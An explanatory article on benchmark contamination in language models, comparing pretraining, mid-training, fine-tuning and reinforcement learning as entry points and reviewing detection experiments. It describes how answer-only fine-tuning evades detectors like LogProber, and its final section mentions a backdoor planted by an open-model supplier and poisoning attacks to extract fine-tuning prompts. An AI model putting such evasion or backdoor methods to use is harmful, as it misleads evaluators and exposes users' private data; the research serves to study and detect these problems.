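# Fine-Tuning versus Pretraining as the Stage Where Benchmark Contamination Enters

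## How models are trained and how test questions get into the data

Benchmark contamination is the presence of a benchmark's test questions, or close equivalents, in a language model's training data. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, such as GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) or MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects). Developers run a model on the questions and publish the percentage it answers correctly. Readers take that percentage as an estimate of how the model would do on other questions of the same kind.

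The estimate holds only if the test questions are new to the model. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a model can work out 600 of them. If it also remembers the answers to 40 of the others from its training data, it scores 64% instead of 60%. The extra four points are score inflation, and the model would not gain them on new questions. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023) describes two harms: people prefer the contaminated model to better ones, and researchers who use it to test a hypothesis may publish a false conclusion or discard a true one.

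Many benchmarks have a training split, which developers may train on, and a test split, which they should keep out of the training data. Developers who use the training split cannot then claim that the model did the task without having seen examples of it.

Test questions can enter at any stage of training, and researchers disagree about which stage is most likely. Some think it is fine-tuning, a short, late stage in which the model learns from chosen examples.

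### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, training lowers the next-token loss:

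$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The logarithm is close to zero when the model gives the token a high probability and strongly negative when the probability is low. If the text is "12 × 7 = 84" and the model gives "84" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum, compared with 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. In pretraining the sum includes every token, so a test question in the data trains the model on the question's wording as well as its answer.

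Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers released the data for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) list 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining data in *Olmo 3*. Pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, make up 76% of it, academic PDFs 14% and code from GitHub 7%. The team kept collections of questions with answers out of this stage because there is too little such material to matter at that scale, and because it moves benchmark scores so much that it would make other data sources harder to compare.

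That material entered during mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on a smaller, selected dataset. For Olmo 3, this phase used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining total. Web pages still make up a little over a quarter of the data. Most of the rest is mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs, instructions with responses and step-by-step reasoning, much of it written by other models. The data is still plain text because the team removed the special markers that separate a user's turn from the model's and joined the messages with blank lines.

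Other developers draw the boundary differently. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on models that pass text through the same layers several times, describes 210 billion tokens of pretraining followed by 100 billion of mid-training. The mid-training data are instructions with responses, and the loss covers only the response tokens, so the stage differs from fine-tuning only in name and size. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that mid-training for NVIDIA's current open model consists of 65.4 billion tokens of mostly raw software-engineering material, such as code repositories and issue reports. Whether a leaked question entered "before fine-tuning" can therefore depend on what a developer calls the stage.

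Fine-tuning proper uses pairs of a prompt and a response. The formula stays the same, though developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum. It uses much less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 used about 45 billion tokens after mid-training. SmolLM3, another open model, used 37.5 billion unique tokens after mid-training, compared with 8 trillion in pretraining. Both amounts are less than 1% of the model's pretraining tokens.

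Some runs are larger. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 47 billion tokens for the version of the model that answers directly and 167 billion for the version that reasons first, with three passes over the data for each. Each version would therefore have trained three times on any test question in its data. The pretraining run in *Closing the Loop* covered only about 9% of its corpus and repeated nothing, while Ettinger's team repeated its best web pages up to seven times.

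In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of imitating a reference text. A program or another model scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. For competitive programming problems, NVIDIA's system compiles and runs the model's code and gives a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. For mathematics and science, a second language model checks the answer, and for open-ended chat, a reward model scores it as a proxy for human preferences. This stage has 120 updates on batches of 8,192 answers, or just under a million answers in total, each limited to 80,000 tokens at first and 128,000 later. If a test question leaks into this stage, the model writes 16 answers to it at a time and each one is scored.

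### The forms contamination takes

A test might include the question "A baker packs 12 rolls in each box. How many rolls are in 7 boxes?", with the answer 84. That question, or a similar one, could appear in training data in several ways.

| Form | Training text | Tokens that count in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | A baker packs 12 rolls in each box. How many rolls are in 7 boxes? Answer: 84. | All |
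| Reworded copy | Seven cartons hold a dozen buns apiece. Find the total number of buns. Answer: 84. | All |
| Question without answer | A baker packs 12 rolls in each box. How many rolls are in 7 boxes? | The question |
| Answer given the question | The baker question as the prompt, "84" as the response | "84" only |
| Data merely like the test | A gardener plants 9 tulips in each of 6 rows. How many tulips is that? Answer: 54. | All |

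Researchers disagree on how many of these count as contamination. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) count a leak only if it gives some signal of the correct answer to at least one test question. This excludes the tulips and any question that appears without its answer, although they expect a question alone to raise scores somewhat. Sainz and colleagues treat exposure to a benchmark's unlabelled text as a kind of contamination too. Their broader definition is better for comparing training stages, because pretraining teaches a model to predict the wording of a question whether or not an answer follows.

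Palavalli's group also considers leaks that contain the answer without the question. A stray "84" is no help with the baker question, but in a summarisation benchmark the leaked summary is the whole answer. Even so, when the group trained GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, on the test summaries alone, it did worse than a model trained without the test set.

Reworded copies are harder to define than exact copies. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, define a semantic duplicate as a training example with the same underlying logic as a test question, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. In their example from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, the test question is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contain another function that does the same thing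 with different code.

Researchers searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining and mid-training data. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Developers normally filter out duplicates by checking for shared strings of text, and the best such filter the researchers tried removed 6.5% of them.

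However, this definition is broad enough to include training examples that pose a more general problem than the test question does. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, so you would expect to find it in any large body of code. The tulip question is borderline for the same reason, since a model that learns to multiply from it can use multiplication to answer the baker question. The figure for MBPP probably reflects how ordinary its problems are at least as much as any leak of the test.

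Training on data that resembles the test can also produce much of the score gain that leaked test questions would. Palavalli's group trained GPT-2 Large either on test questions or on an equal number of other questions from the same source, then fine-tuned both versions in the same way. The two versions mostly scored about the same. The result may not hold for much larger models, but it suggests that not every unexpected gain is proof that the test questions themselves were in the data.

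### Accidental and deliberate routes

Contamination is deliberate when someone knowingly adds test questions to the training data, and accidental otherwise. Most known routes are accidental.

The oldest route for test questions into training data is the web crawl. Benchmark authors post their test sets on GitHub and elsewhere, other people copy them, and crawlers collect the pages. Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024) compiled 566 reports on training corpora and models in *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*. The corpora in these reports come mainly from Common Crawl, GitHub or a mixture of sources.

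Only a small share of web documents contain near-exact copies of test questions. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a pretraining corpus, compared about 62 million documents with nine benchmarks and found 243 that overlapped, or roughly one in 255,000. Those 243 documents overlapped with 517 test items. At the same rate, about 15,000 of the 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix would overlap with a benchmark.

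Public instruction datasets are another route. Flan, a widely used collection, consists of existing benchmarks rewritten as instructions using templates. Ettinger and colleagues screened their mid-training sources and found complete validation or test splits. Much of the contamination was in older public datasets such as Flan. The same datasets can be used in fine-tuning, so they can contaminate both stages. Test questions also reach reinforcement learning data this way. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of about half of one benchmark's test set in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data.

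In 2023 Sainz and colleagues judged contamination to be much less frequent in fine-tuning than in pretraining, reasoning that researchers have to document their fine-tuning data. That reasoning has weakened as the data have grown. NVIDIA's team checked the post-training data of its 2026 models against 30 benchmarks. They shortlisted samples that resembled a test question in wording or meaning, then had a language model judge each pair. They removed 20,671 samples, 14,793 for fine-tuning and 5,878 for reinforcement learning, which matched 1,808 test questions, or 6.0% of the total. The team also planted altered test questions to check the method. The judge caught 87.5% of them for one benchmark and 79.1% for another, so some contamination probably remained.

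About one in 1,100 samples was removed, a far higher rate than in the FLUX corpus. But the two rates do not show that fine-tuning data is more contaminated than pretraining data, because the searches covered different benchmarks and used different methods. NVIDIA's search could catch paraphrases and translations, while the FLUX search could catch only close matches of wording.

Text generated by another model can add test questions to the training data that a search of the original sources would not find. Developers now commonly have a stronger "teacher" model write the responses for fine-tuning, and sometimes the questions too. NVIDIA used Kimi K3 for mathematics and science, DeepSeek V4 Pro for proofs and GLM-5.2 for competitive programming. A teacher that was trained on a test set can reproduce parts of it, perhaps reworded, and the new model's developers often cannot inspect the teacher's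 training data.

Test questions can also enter the training data through user logs. People evaluate deployed models by sending them benchmark questions, and the company may later train on what users typed. Sainz and colleagues point out that a company has a commercial reason to retrain on the tasks where its model did badly. The logs often contain questions without the official answers, although prompts with solved examples include the answers to those examples.

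Anyone with access to the training data can deliberately add a test file at any stage. Deliberately training on material similar to the test is more common, or at least more openly reported. The mid-training mix in *Closing the Loop* includes the training splits of GSM8K and other benchmarks on which its developers evaluate the model, after they removed any document that shared a run of 13 tokens with a test example. The Olmo team generated 100 new problems modeled on each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, with the stated aim of improving the score on that benchmark. NVIDIA's engineers compared their training questions with the categories of a finance benchmark and wrote more where they found gaps. None of these practices is meant to put test questions into the data, but they show that developers routinely shape training data around benchmarks.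 This makes intent hard to judge from outside when a test set does appear in the data, because the text is the same whether it was included by mistake or added to raise the score.

### Two meanings of "more likely"

The claim that contamination is more likely to enter at fine-tuning can be an answer to either of two questions. The first is where a developer willing to cheat for a higher score would add the test data. That depends on how much each copy of the data raises the score at each stage, whether the gain lasts to the final model, how much adding the data costs, and how easily an outsider could notice.

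When nobody intends to cheat, the stage at which test questions most often get in depends on where the data come from, how much there is, and how carefully developers screen it. Web crawls could be the most common source of accidental contamination and still be a poor place to cheat. Similarly, a test split that someone forgot to remove from a public dataset is weak evidence of what a developer would do to cheat deliberately.

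Any answer about accidental contamination also depends on whether we count documents or models. Contamination in the FLUX corpus was negligible as a share of documents, but one leaked file among trillions of tokens is enough to count a model's pretraining as contaminated.

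## Three views on where contamination enters

Some researchers say contamination matters most in fine-tuning, and others say it matters most in pretraining. A third view is that nobody can judge the stages separately. Most published statements on the question are a sentence or two in a paper about something else, such as a method for detecting contamination, so a full argument for any of the three views has to draw on several papers.

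### The case for fine-tuning

This argument concerns a developer who wants a higher score and is willing to cheat:

1. Fine-tuning usually corrects a model only on the tokens of the answer. The model can therefore memorise the answers to test questions without learning to predict the questions.
2. Little training follows fine-tuning, so little can erase the memorised answers before release.
3. Researchers built most detectors for pretraining, where the model learns the wording of the question too. Those detectors miss a model that has memorised only answers.
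4. Each copy of a test question raises the final score more in fine-tuning than in pretraining.
5. Fine-tuning is cheap, and a developer can repeat it until the score is high enough.
6. A developer who cheats will choose the stage with the largest lasting gain for the least cost and risk.
7. Therefore, such a developer will most likely add test data during fine-tuning.

None of the papers that supply these premises makes the whole argument. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) supply the premise about answers in *LogProber*, which presents a detector of the same name. It measures how easily a model predicts the wording of a question, because a model that predicts it very easily has probably trained on it. They warn that LogProber works less well when a model has trained only on the answer, which they write is "more likely to occur during fine-tuning". They say that contamination with the question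 and answer together typically comes from pretraining.

This claim describes what kind of contamination each stage produces, but not how often. Suppose pretraining contaminated 100 models with full questions and answers, and fine-tuning contaminated five with answers alone. All the answer-only cases would come from fine-tuning, but pretraining would still be the more common source of contamination.

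In *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024) hypothesise that contamination from fine-tuning is much harder to detect than contamination from pretraining, for two reasons. First, a model is usually trained on its fine-tuning data only one to three times, but it is often trained on the same pretraining passage repeatedly because developers cut the text into overlapping windows. Second, developers rewrite answers for fine-tuning, for example by replacing a bare "84" with several lines of reasoning that end in 84, so the training text no longer matches the benchmark.

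The second reason is stronger. Some recent pretraining runs repeat no data, while the Mellum2 developers went through their fine-tuning data three times. And if a leak is harder to detect because the model saw it less often, it should also raise the score less, which makes it less useful for cheating.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that the developer's own staff can also miss contamination. When fine-tuning data overlaps with a benchmark, the loss falls, accuracy on the benchmark rises and nothing in the training statistics looks wrong, so the result looks like real improvement. Finding the leak takes a separate check, such as an unpublished version of the benchmark. This applies to both accidental and deliberate leaks, and would probably apply to pretraining too, so it does little to distinguish the two stages.

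Support for the other premises is more indirect. Ettinger and colleagues concentrated their search for leaked test questions on mid-training and the stage after it, citing earlier findings that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. The same reasoning extends to fine-tuning, which comes later still, though fine-tuning is not the end of training for the many current models that then go through a long reinforcement learning stage. As for the compute required, Yax's team contaminated a seven-billion-parameter model in five to eight hours on a single GPU.

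Some researchers also seem to assume that cheating happens during fine-tuning. Palavalli and colleagues use the label "cheating" for an experimental condition in which they fine-tune a model on the test split, and they call exposure during pretraining "standard contamination". These are only labels for experiments, but they match the idea that test data enters fine-tuning by choice and pretraining by mistake.

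The premises about erasure and score gains also matter for accidental leaks, because they determine which ones still affect the finished model's score.

### The case for pretraining

The argument for pretraining is mainly about accidents:

1. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, where copies of test questions circulate.
2. Developers cannot screen all of this text. Finding duplicates is difficult at that scale, and nobody knows in advance which benchmarks researchers will use.
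3. Fine-tuning data is much smaller, and researchers select and document it.
4. Most contamination is accidental, and accidents are most common where there is the most data and the least checking.
5. Therefore, most contamination enters during pretraining.

Sainz and colleagues came closest to stating all of this in 2023. They considered it unrealistic to keep pretraining data completely free of contamination. They thought contamination was "much less frequent" in fine-tuning, because researchers had to document their data in order to publish. Their examples were Flan, OPT-IML Bench, Super-NaturalInstructions and P3, all public collections of fine-tuning tasks.

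The cases they could cite fitted this view. Researchers had found test splits copied from GitHub in C4, a web corpus that several models trained on. GPT-3's developers had admitted that a bug in their filter let several benchmarks through. OpenAI had also reported accidentally mixing parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, into GPT-4's training data. But as Sainz and colleagues also noted, most research on contamination had searched pretraining data for matching text. The scarcity of known cases in fine-tuning data may therefore reflect how seldom researchers looked there.

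Samuel and colleagues agree that contamination is most likely in pretraining, because developers scrape huge amounts of text and curate it very little. They also hold that contamination from fine-tuning is harder to find. Both claims can be true, but if the second is, it is difficult to confirm the first by counting known cases, because the count would miss more of the contamination from fine-tuning.

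*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) also treats contamination as accidental, defining the fine-tuning kind as unintentional exposure to evaluation data. That definition excludes developers who add test files on purpose, and the argument that contamination enters at fine-tuning is entirely about those developers. Much of the disagreement between the two views may come from this difference in subject.

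### What has changed since 2023

The claim about documentation relied on a norm of academic publishing. It described Flan and similar collections reasonably well, since their creators listed the datasets they had used. It described commercial models less well even then, as Sainz and colleagues pointed out that companies kept the training data of the best models secret.

Documentation also does not keep test questions out. Ettinger's team found benchmark splits in Flan even though Flan is documented. Good records make such a leak easier to find, but someone still has to look for it and remove it.

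Companies' disclosure has since improved and then worsened. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models. The average score out of 100 was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from the 2025 edition's revised indicators and added companies, but some companies had also stopped publishing information they used to publish. Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least, and none of the 13 adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used.

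That index does not give separate results for fine-tuning data. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, scores the base model's data separately from the data behind the version people use. Its editors argue that a developer who builds on an already fine-tuned model should disclose every dataset in the chain. They report that developers frequently claim full openness while obscuring crucial parts of that chain. Some developers release the model's parameters but none of the data, and Liesenfeld (2025) criticised Mistral for doing this with its Mistral 3 models.

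The Olmo team released all of its data and NVIDIA counted contaminated samples, but these exceptions were the developers' own choices. The requirement Sainz and colleagues had in mind does not bind a company that can release a model without publishing a research paper. For most commercial models, outsiders can no longer assume that documentation keeps fine-tuning data clean. The argument based on the size and light curation of web text still stands because it does not depend on documentation.

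Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, take a position between the two views. They advise researchers to focus on fine-tuning when developers fine-tune the model before use, and on pretraining when people use the model directly after pretraining. They base this on experiments with code models, in which extensive fine-tuning removed the advantage small models had gained from test data in pretraining.

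Yang's team describe direct use as the normal case for large language models. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, consider it relatively rare, because most models now go through further training before release. If they are right, the advice from Yang's team points to fine-tuning for most current models. However, Yang's team showed that contamination from pretraining can fade, which is a reason to worry less about pretraining. They never tested what happens when test data enters during fine-tuning.

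### The case that the stages cannot be separated

The third argument rejects the choice between the two stages:

1. Mid-training combines the methods of pretraining with the data of fine-tuning, so a leak there does not clearly belong to either stage.
2. The effect of a leak at one stage depends on what the developer does at the others.
3. Training on the type of task in a benchmark can raise the score substantially without any test question in the data, and developers can do this at any stage.
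4. Therefore, a high score does not reveal at which stage contamination entered, or whether there was any.

The premise about mid-training has good support. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that the instruction data in this phase is structured like post-training data, and that using it for as little as 1% of the training samples greatly reduces the instruction tuning a model needs afterwards. Some of the learning that used to happen in fine-tuning now happens earlier.

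Olmo 3's mid-training data includes 5 billion tokens from Flan and 1.1 billion from the fine-tuning set of Tülu 3, an earlier open model. If the Olmo team had missed a test question in one of those sets, someone who classified leaks by type of data would attribute it to fine-tuning, while someone who classified them by when they occurred would attribute it to pretraining.

Kocyigit and Yildirim found that information leaked in pretraining was "merely submerged not erased" by later training, and that post-training on clean data brought it back. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that older public benchmarks can be contaminated in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. The paper's detector worked better on questions with weaker signs of exposure in pretraining.

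The stages can still be separated experimentally, and these papers do not conclude otherwise. Kocyigit and Yildirim did so by contaminating one stage and keeping the next one clean. The stages can also differ even if the boundary between them is unclear. Researchers could drop the names of the stages and instead ask how late in training a leak occurred, which tokens counted in the loss, and how often the model saw the question. Most of the premises in the argument for fine-tuning would still hold in those terms, but they would also apply to some mid-training.

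### Training on the test task

The premise about the type of task comes from Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about the evaluation during training, such as adding instruction data to pretraining or choosing data by its effect on benchmark scores. They consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and distinguish it from contamination.

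They compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, because technical reports from about then begin to mention such practices. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

Here $A$ is accuracy and $C$ is the computation used in pretraining. Below the threshold $c_e$, models do no better than guessing, which gives accuracy $r$. Above it, accuracy rises with the logarithm of computation at rate $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. The number of interest is $\theta$, the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same computation.

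The newer models' advantage was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The team then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. This reduced the advantage to 0.5 points on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant. Older models gained much more than newer ones, as you would expect if the newer ones had already been trained on similar material. The researchers also fine-tuned only some copies of the older models, which recreated gaps of similar size, at 8.6 and 22.3 points.

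The disappearance of the gap does not rule out contamination. If newer models had memorised test questions, fine-tuning on other material might have erased the resulting advantage too. Comparing question formats gives better evidence. In the completion format, the prompt contains only the question, and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt also lists the options, and the model picks one. The team tested the models in both formats on the same questions from MMLU, ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense).

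| Benchmark | Gap in completion format (points) | Gap in multiple-choice format (points) | Multiple-choice gap after equal fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Newer models had a clear advantage only in the multiple-choice format. If they had memorised more answers, they should have done better in both formats. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models are better at handling multiple-choice questions and do not necessarily know more. The explanation is convincing for these three benchmarks, but the test covers no mathematics, so it cannot exclude memorisation on GSM8K, where the original gap was largest.

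There is evidence that practice alone can raise mathematics scores substantially. The Olmo team took a set of synthetic problems that an earlier team had created to improve mathematical ability, as measured by GSM8K, and filtered it to remove test questions. In a short trial run, training on half of this material mixed with web text raised the GSM8K score by 38.2 points.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. They likewise recommend giving all models equal practice before comparing them.

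Their results show that a high score is poor evidence of contamination at any stage, but there is other evidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) separates "benchmaxxing", optimising for a benchmark without its test questions, from "benchleaking", where the test questions enter the training data. A model that has only practised the task should do worse on altered or fresh versions of the questions, while one that trained on the test may reproduce questions and answers that were not in its input. If researchers find such evidence in a base model, they can rule out fine-tuning as the source, at least if the developer's account of the base model is accurate.

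### The cruxes

The choice between the three views depends on a few questions of fact.

- **How much contamination is deliberate?** If most of it is, the argument for fine-tuning matters more, and if most is accidental, the argument for pretraining does. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found that contamination favoured particular models in only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark. Such even contamination looks more like a shared source than like individual cheating. But the shared source could be a public fine-tuning dataset as easily as the web, and the audit can miss a developer who trains on reworded test questions.

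- **Does later training erase what a model memorised in pretraining?** If it does, contamination in fine-tuning has more effect on the finished model. If the memories last, pretraining matters more. If they fade and then return depending on the kind of post-training, that supports the view that the stages cannot be separated.

- **Can outsiders detect a model that has memorised only answers?** If they cannot, fine-tuning is a safer place to cheat, and the list of known cases understates how often it happens. If they can, a shortage of known cases from fine-tuning would be real evidence for pretraining.

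- **How much does one copy of a test question raise the score at each stage, and how many copies are there?** A larger gain per copy favours fine-tuning. But if one copy in fine-tuning is worth ten in pretraining and the web contains a hundred, pretraining would still have the larger effect.

- **How carefully do developers screen fine-tuning data?** Thorough screening would restore much of the 2023 argument for pretraining. If developers screen it poorly, or take it from other models without checking, accidents in fine-tuning could be common too.

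- **Could a developer cheat just as well in mid-training?** If cheating there is affordable and hard to detect, fine-tuning has no special appeal and the border between the stages matters less. If mid-training costs much more to repeat, or leaves the question's wording in the model for detectors to find, a cheating developer would still prefer fine-tuning.

- **How much of an unexpected gain comes from practice on the task?** If practice explains most of it, there may be little contamination to assign to any stage, and scores alone cannot settle the matter. If large gains remain after all models have had equal practice, contamination becomes a more plausible explanation, and it makes sense to ask where it entered.

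## What a model memorises when only the answers are trained on

The argument that contamination enters during fine-tuning starts from the claim that a model can memorise the answers to a test without memorising its questions. Whether this happens depends on which tokens are included in the loss.

### The two losses

Take a test item with a question of $m$ tokens, $q_1, \dots, q_m$, and an answer of $n$ tokens, $a_1, \dots, a_n$. Question-and-answer training lowers $L_{QA}$, and answer-only training lowers $L_A$:

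$$\begin{aligned} L_{QA}(\theta) &= -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(q_i \mid q_{<i}) \; - \; \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(a_j \mid q, a_{<j}) \\ L_{A}(\theta) &= -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(a_j \mid q, a_{<j}) \end{aligned}$$

Here $q_{<i}$ means the question's tokens before the $i$-th. Both losses have the same sum over the answer, but only $L_{QA}$ also has a sum over the question. Developers call training only on the answer "masking the question", which is slightly misleading because the model still receives the whole question as input.

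One of the questions in an experiment by Yax and colleagues begins "A scarf costs 210€ more than a hat." Together the two items cost 220€, and the model has to give the price of the hat. The hat costs 5€ and the scarf 215€, but 10€ is the tempting answer. Suppose that an untrained model continues "The hat costs" with "10" at a probability of 0.7 and with "5" at 0.1. Answer-only training then works like this:

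1. The model reads the question and computes internal values for each of its tokens.
2. After "The hat costs", it combines those values into a raw score for every possible next token, and turns the scores into probabilities.
3. The right token is "5", so the loss there is $-\log 0.1$, or about 2.3. Its slope is $p - 1$ for the right token's score and $p$ for any other token's. Training therefore pushes the score of "5" up with a strength of 0.9 and the score of "10" down with a strength of 0.7.
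4. Training then works backwards through every computation that contributed to those scores, including the ones performed on the question, and adjusts the parameters involved.

After enough repetitions, the model outputs "5" when given this question. It has learned a one-way link from the question to the answer.

As it reads the question, the model also gives each word a probability. It might give "scarf" a probability of 0.0005 after "A". Raising that to 0.99 would lower $L_{QA}$ by about 7.6 but leave $L_A$ unchanged, because $L_A$ only counts the words of the answer. Answer-only training can still shift the probabilities of the question's words as a side effect, since the model uses the same parameters to read the question and to predict it.

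If we count every word, number, currency sign and punctuation mark as one token, the question in its original wording has 28 tokens and the answer "The hat costs 5€." has 6. (Real tokenisers split text a little differently.)

| | Question and answer | Answer only | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections on the question | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Corrections on the answer | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total for one exposure | 34 | 6 | 28 |
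| Total for 30 exposures | 1,020 | 180 | 840 |

Masking the prompt doesn't reduce what the model learns about the answer, and may increase it. If the loss is averaged over the unmasked tokens in each example, then in a 34-token example with a 6-token answer, each answer token has a weight of 1/6 with masking and 1/34 without it.

### The LogProber experiment

LogProber looks for the part that answer-only training leaves out. It runs the model on a question, without the answer, and records the log-probability $\ell$ of each token. If the model knows the text by heart, it soon recognises it, and the remaining log-probabilities are close to zero. The algorithm sorts the log-probabilities from lowest to highest, averages their running totals and takes the logarithm of the result. This gives the Safe Score:

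$$S = \log\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ell_{(i)}\right), \qquad \ell_{(1)} \le \dots \le \ell_{(m)}$$

A low score means that the model assigned high probability to the question's tokens. For a 28-token question with a log-probability of −2 at every token, $S$ is 3.4. At −0.1 per token, it is 0.4. Yax and colleagues found by trial that a score below 1 usually indicates contamination. The score also rises with length. A question of 280 tokens at −0.1 each would score 2.6, so a threshold that suits short questions may fail to flag long ones that the model predicts well.

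The questions came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of seven short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. The originals are all over the internet. The researchers tested them on Llama 1 7B, along with seven new versions, such as the scarf question, that were published after the model was trained. The originals averaged −0.40 and the new versions 2.64.

They then deliberately contaminated the model with the new versions. They added ten copies of each question to Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with responses, and trained for three passes, so each question appeared 30 times. Alpaca's training code computes the loss only on the response, so the researchers chose what the model would learn by moving text between the instruction and response fields. For answer-only training, they put the question in the instruction and the answer in the response. For question-and-answer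 training, they put both in the response. For question-only training, they put the question in the response and left out the answer. They trained a fourth model on Alpaca alone.

| Training | Safe Score on the new questions | Accuracy on the new questions |
|---|---|---|
| None of the questions | 2.98 | Average |
| Question and answer | −0.83 | Very high |
| Answer only | No sign of contamination | Very high |
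| Question only | Clear contamination | No higher than without the questions |

The paper gives two of the scores as numbers and plots the other results. Question-and-answer training reduced the model's accumulated surprise, the quantity inside the logarithm, from about 20 to about 0.4. The answer-only model did as well on the test as a thoroughly contaminated one but still assigned the questions low probability.

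With only seven questions, each accounts for 14 percentage points of accuracy, so the experiment can detect a jump from average to nearly perfect but not a modest difference between two kinds of training. Thirty exposures are also many more than the one to three passes usual in fine-tuning. And because the researchers measured accuracy on the questions they had trained on, a high score could mean that the model memorised "5" or that it learned to set up the equation.

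Including the question in the loss does not guarantee that the model memorises it, either. In a further test, the same team trained a Qwen2.5 model on 100 MMLU test questions with their answers, copied 100 times each. LogProber flagged 95% of them at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, but 13% at a tenth of that rate. The team suspects that answers are easier to retrieve than questions because the model has the whole question as a cue when it reaches the answer.

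### Newer models and made-up codes

The part of the result about answers holds up well in recent models. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted 64 artificial records in a fine-tuning set of about 10,000 bank customers' queries. Each record paired a customer's name with a made-up four-digit code. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, trained the company's open model GPT-OSS-20B with answer-only loss. The code was always in the response, and they varied whether it was also in the prompt.

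Afterwards they removed the code from the prompt and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability that the model gave them. They report the rank $r$ of the right code as its exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 10{,}000 - \log_2 r$$

A code ranked first has an exposure of 13.29, and one ranked in the middle, where chance would put it, has an exposure of 1. When the training prompts did not contain the code, the median exposure reached 13.29 after 16 appearances, about half as many as in the Llama experiment, but when the prompts did contain it, the median was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances. The models trained with the code in the prompt had learned to copy it, and when the researchers put a different code there, the models repeated that one every time.

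So a model can produce the right answer dozens of times in training without memorising it if the prompt supplies the answer. Schwarzschild and colleagues also tried prompts that gave the code in encoded form, for example as a chain of fruit names that the model could decode with a rule. Exposure generally fell between the two extremes.

A test question resembles the disguised code. The scarf question completely determines its answer, but the model has to work it out. If the analogy holds, a model trained only on answers memorises most about the questions it cannot yet solve and least about the ones it can. Memorising can raise the score only on the questions it cannot yet solve. This is an inference, because the experiment used codes rather than reasoning problems.

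### Traces of masked questions

Evidence on whether models learn masked questions comes mainly from privacy research on whether someone could extract a company's prompts from its fine-tuned model. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor that the supplier of an open model can plant to retrieve the prompts others later fine-tune it on. The paper reports that the attack became infeasible when the fine-tuning loss excluded the prompts.

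*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that masking reduced near-verbatim extraction of instructions for every combination of model and dataset. Even with masking, an attacker's poisoning of the training still increased extraction of the instructions' meaning in all four combinations, and slightly increased near-verbatim extraction in three. A model may therefore retain more of a masked prompt's meaning than its wording. The effect would probably be smaller in an ordinary contaminated model, because this attack was designed to produce it.

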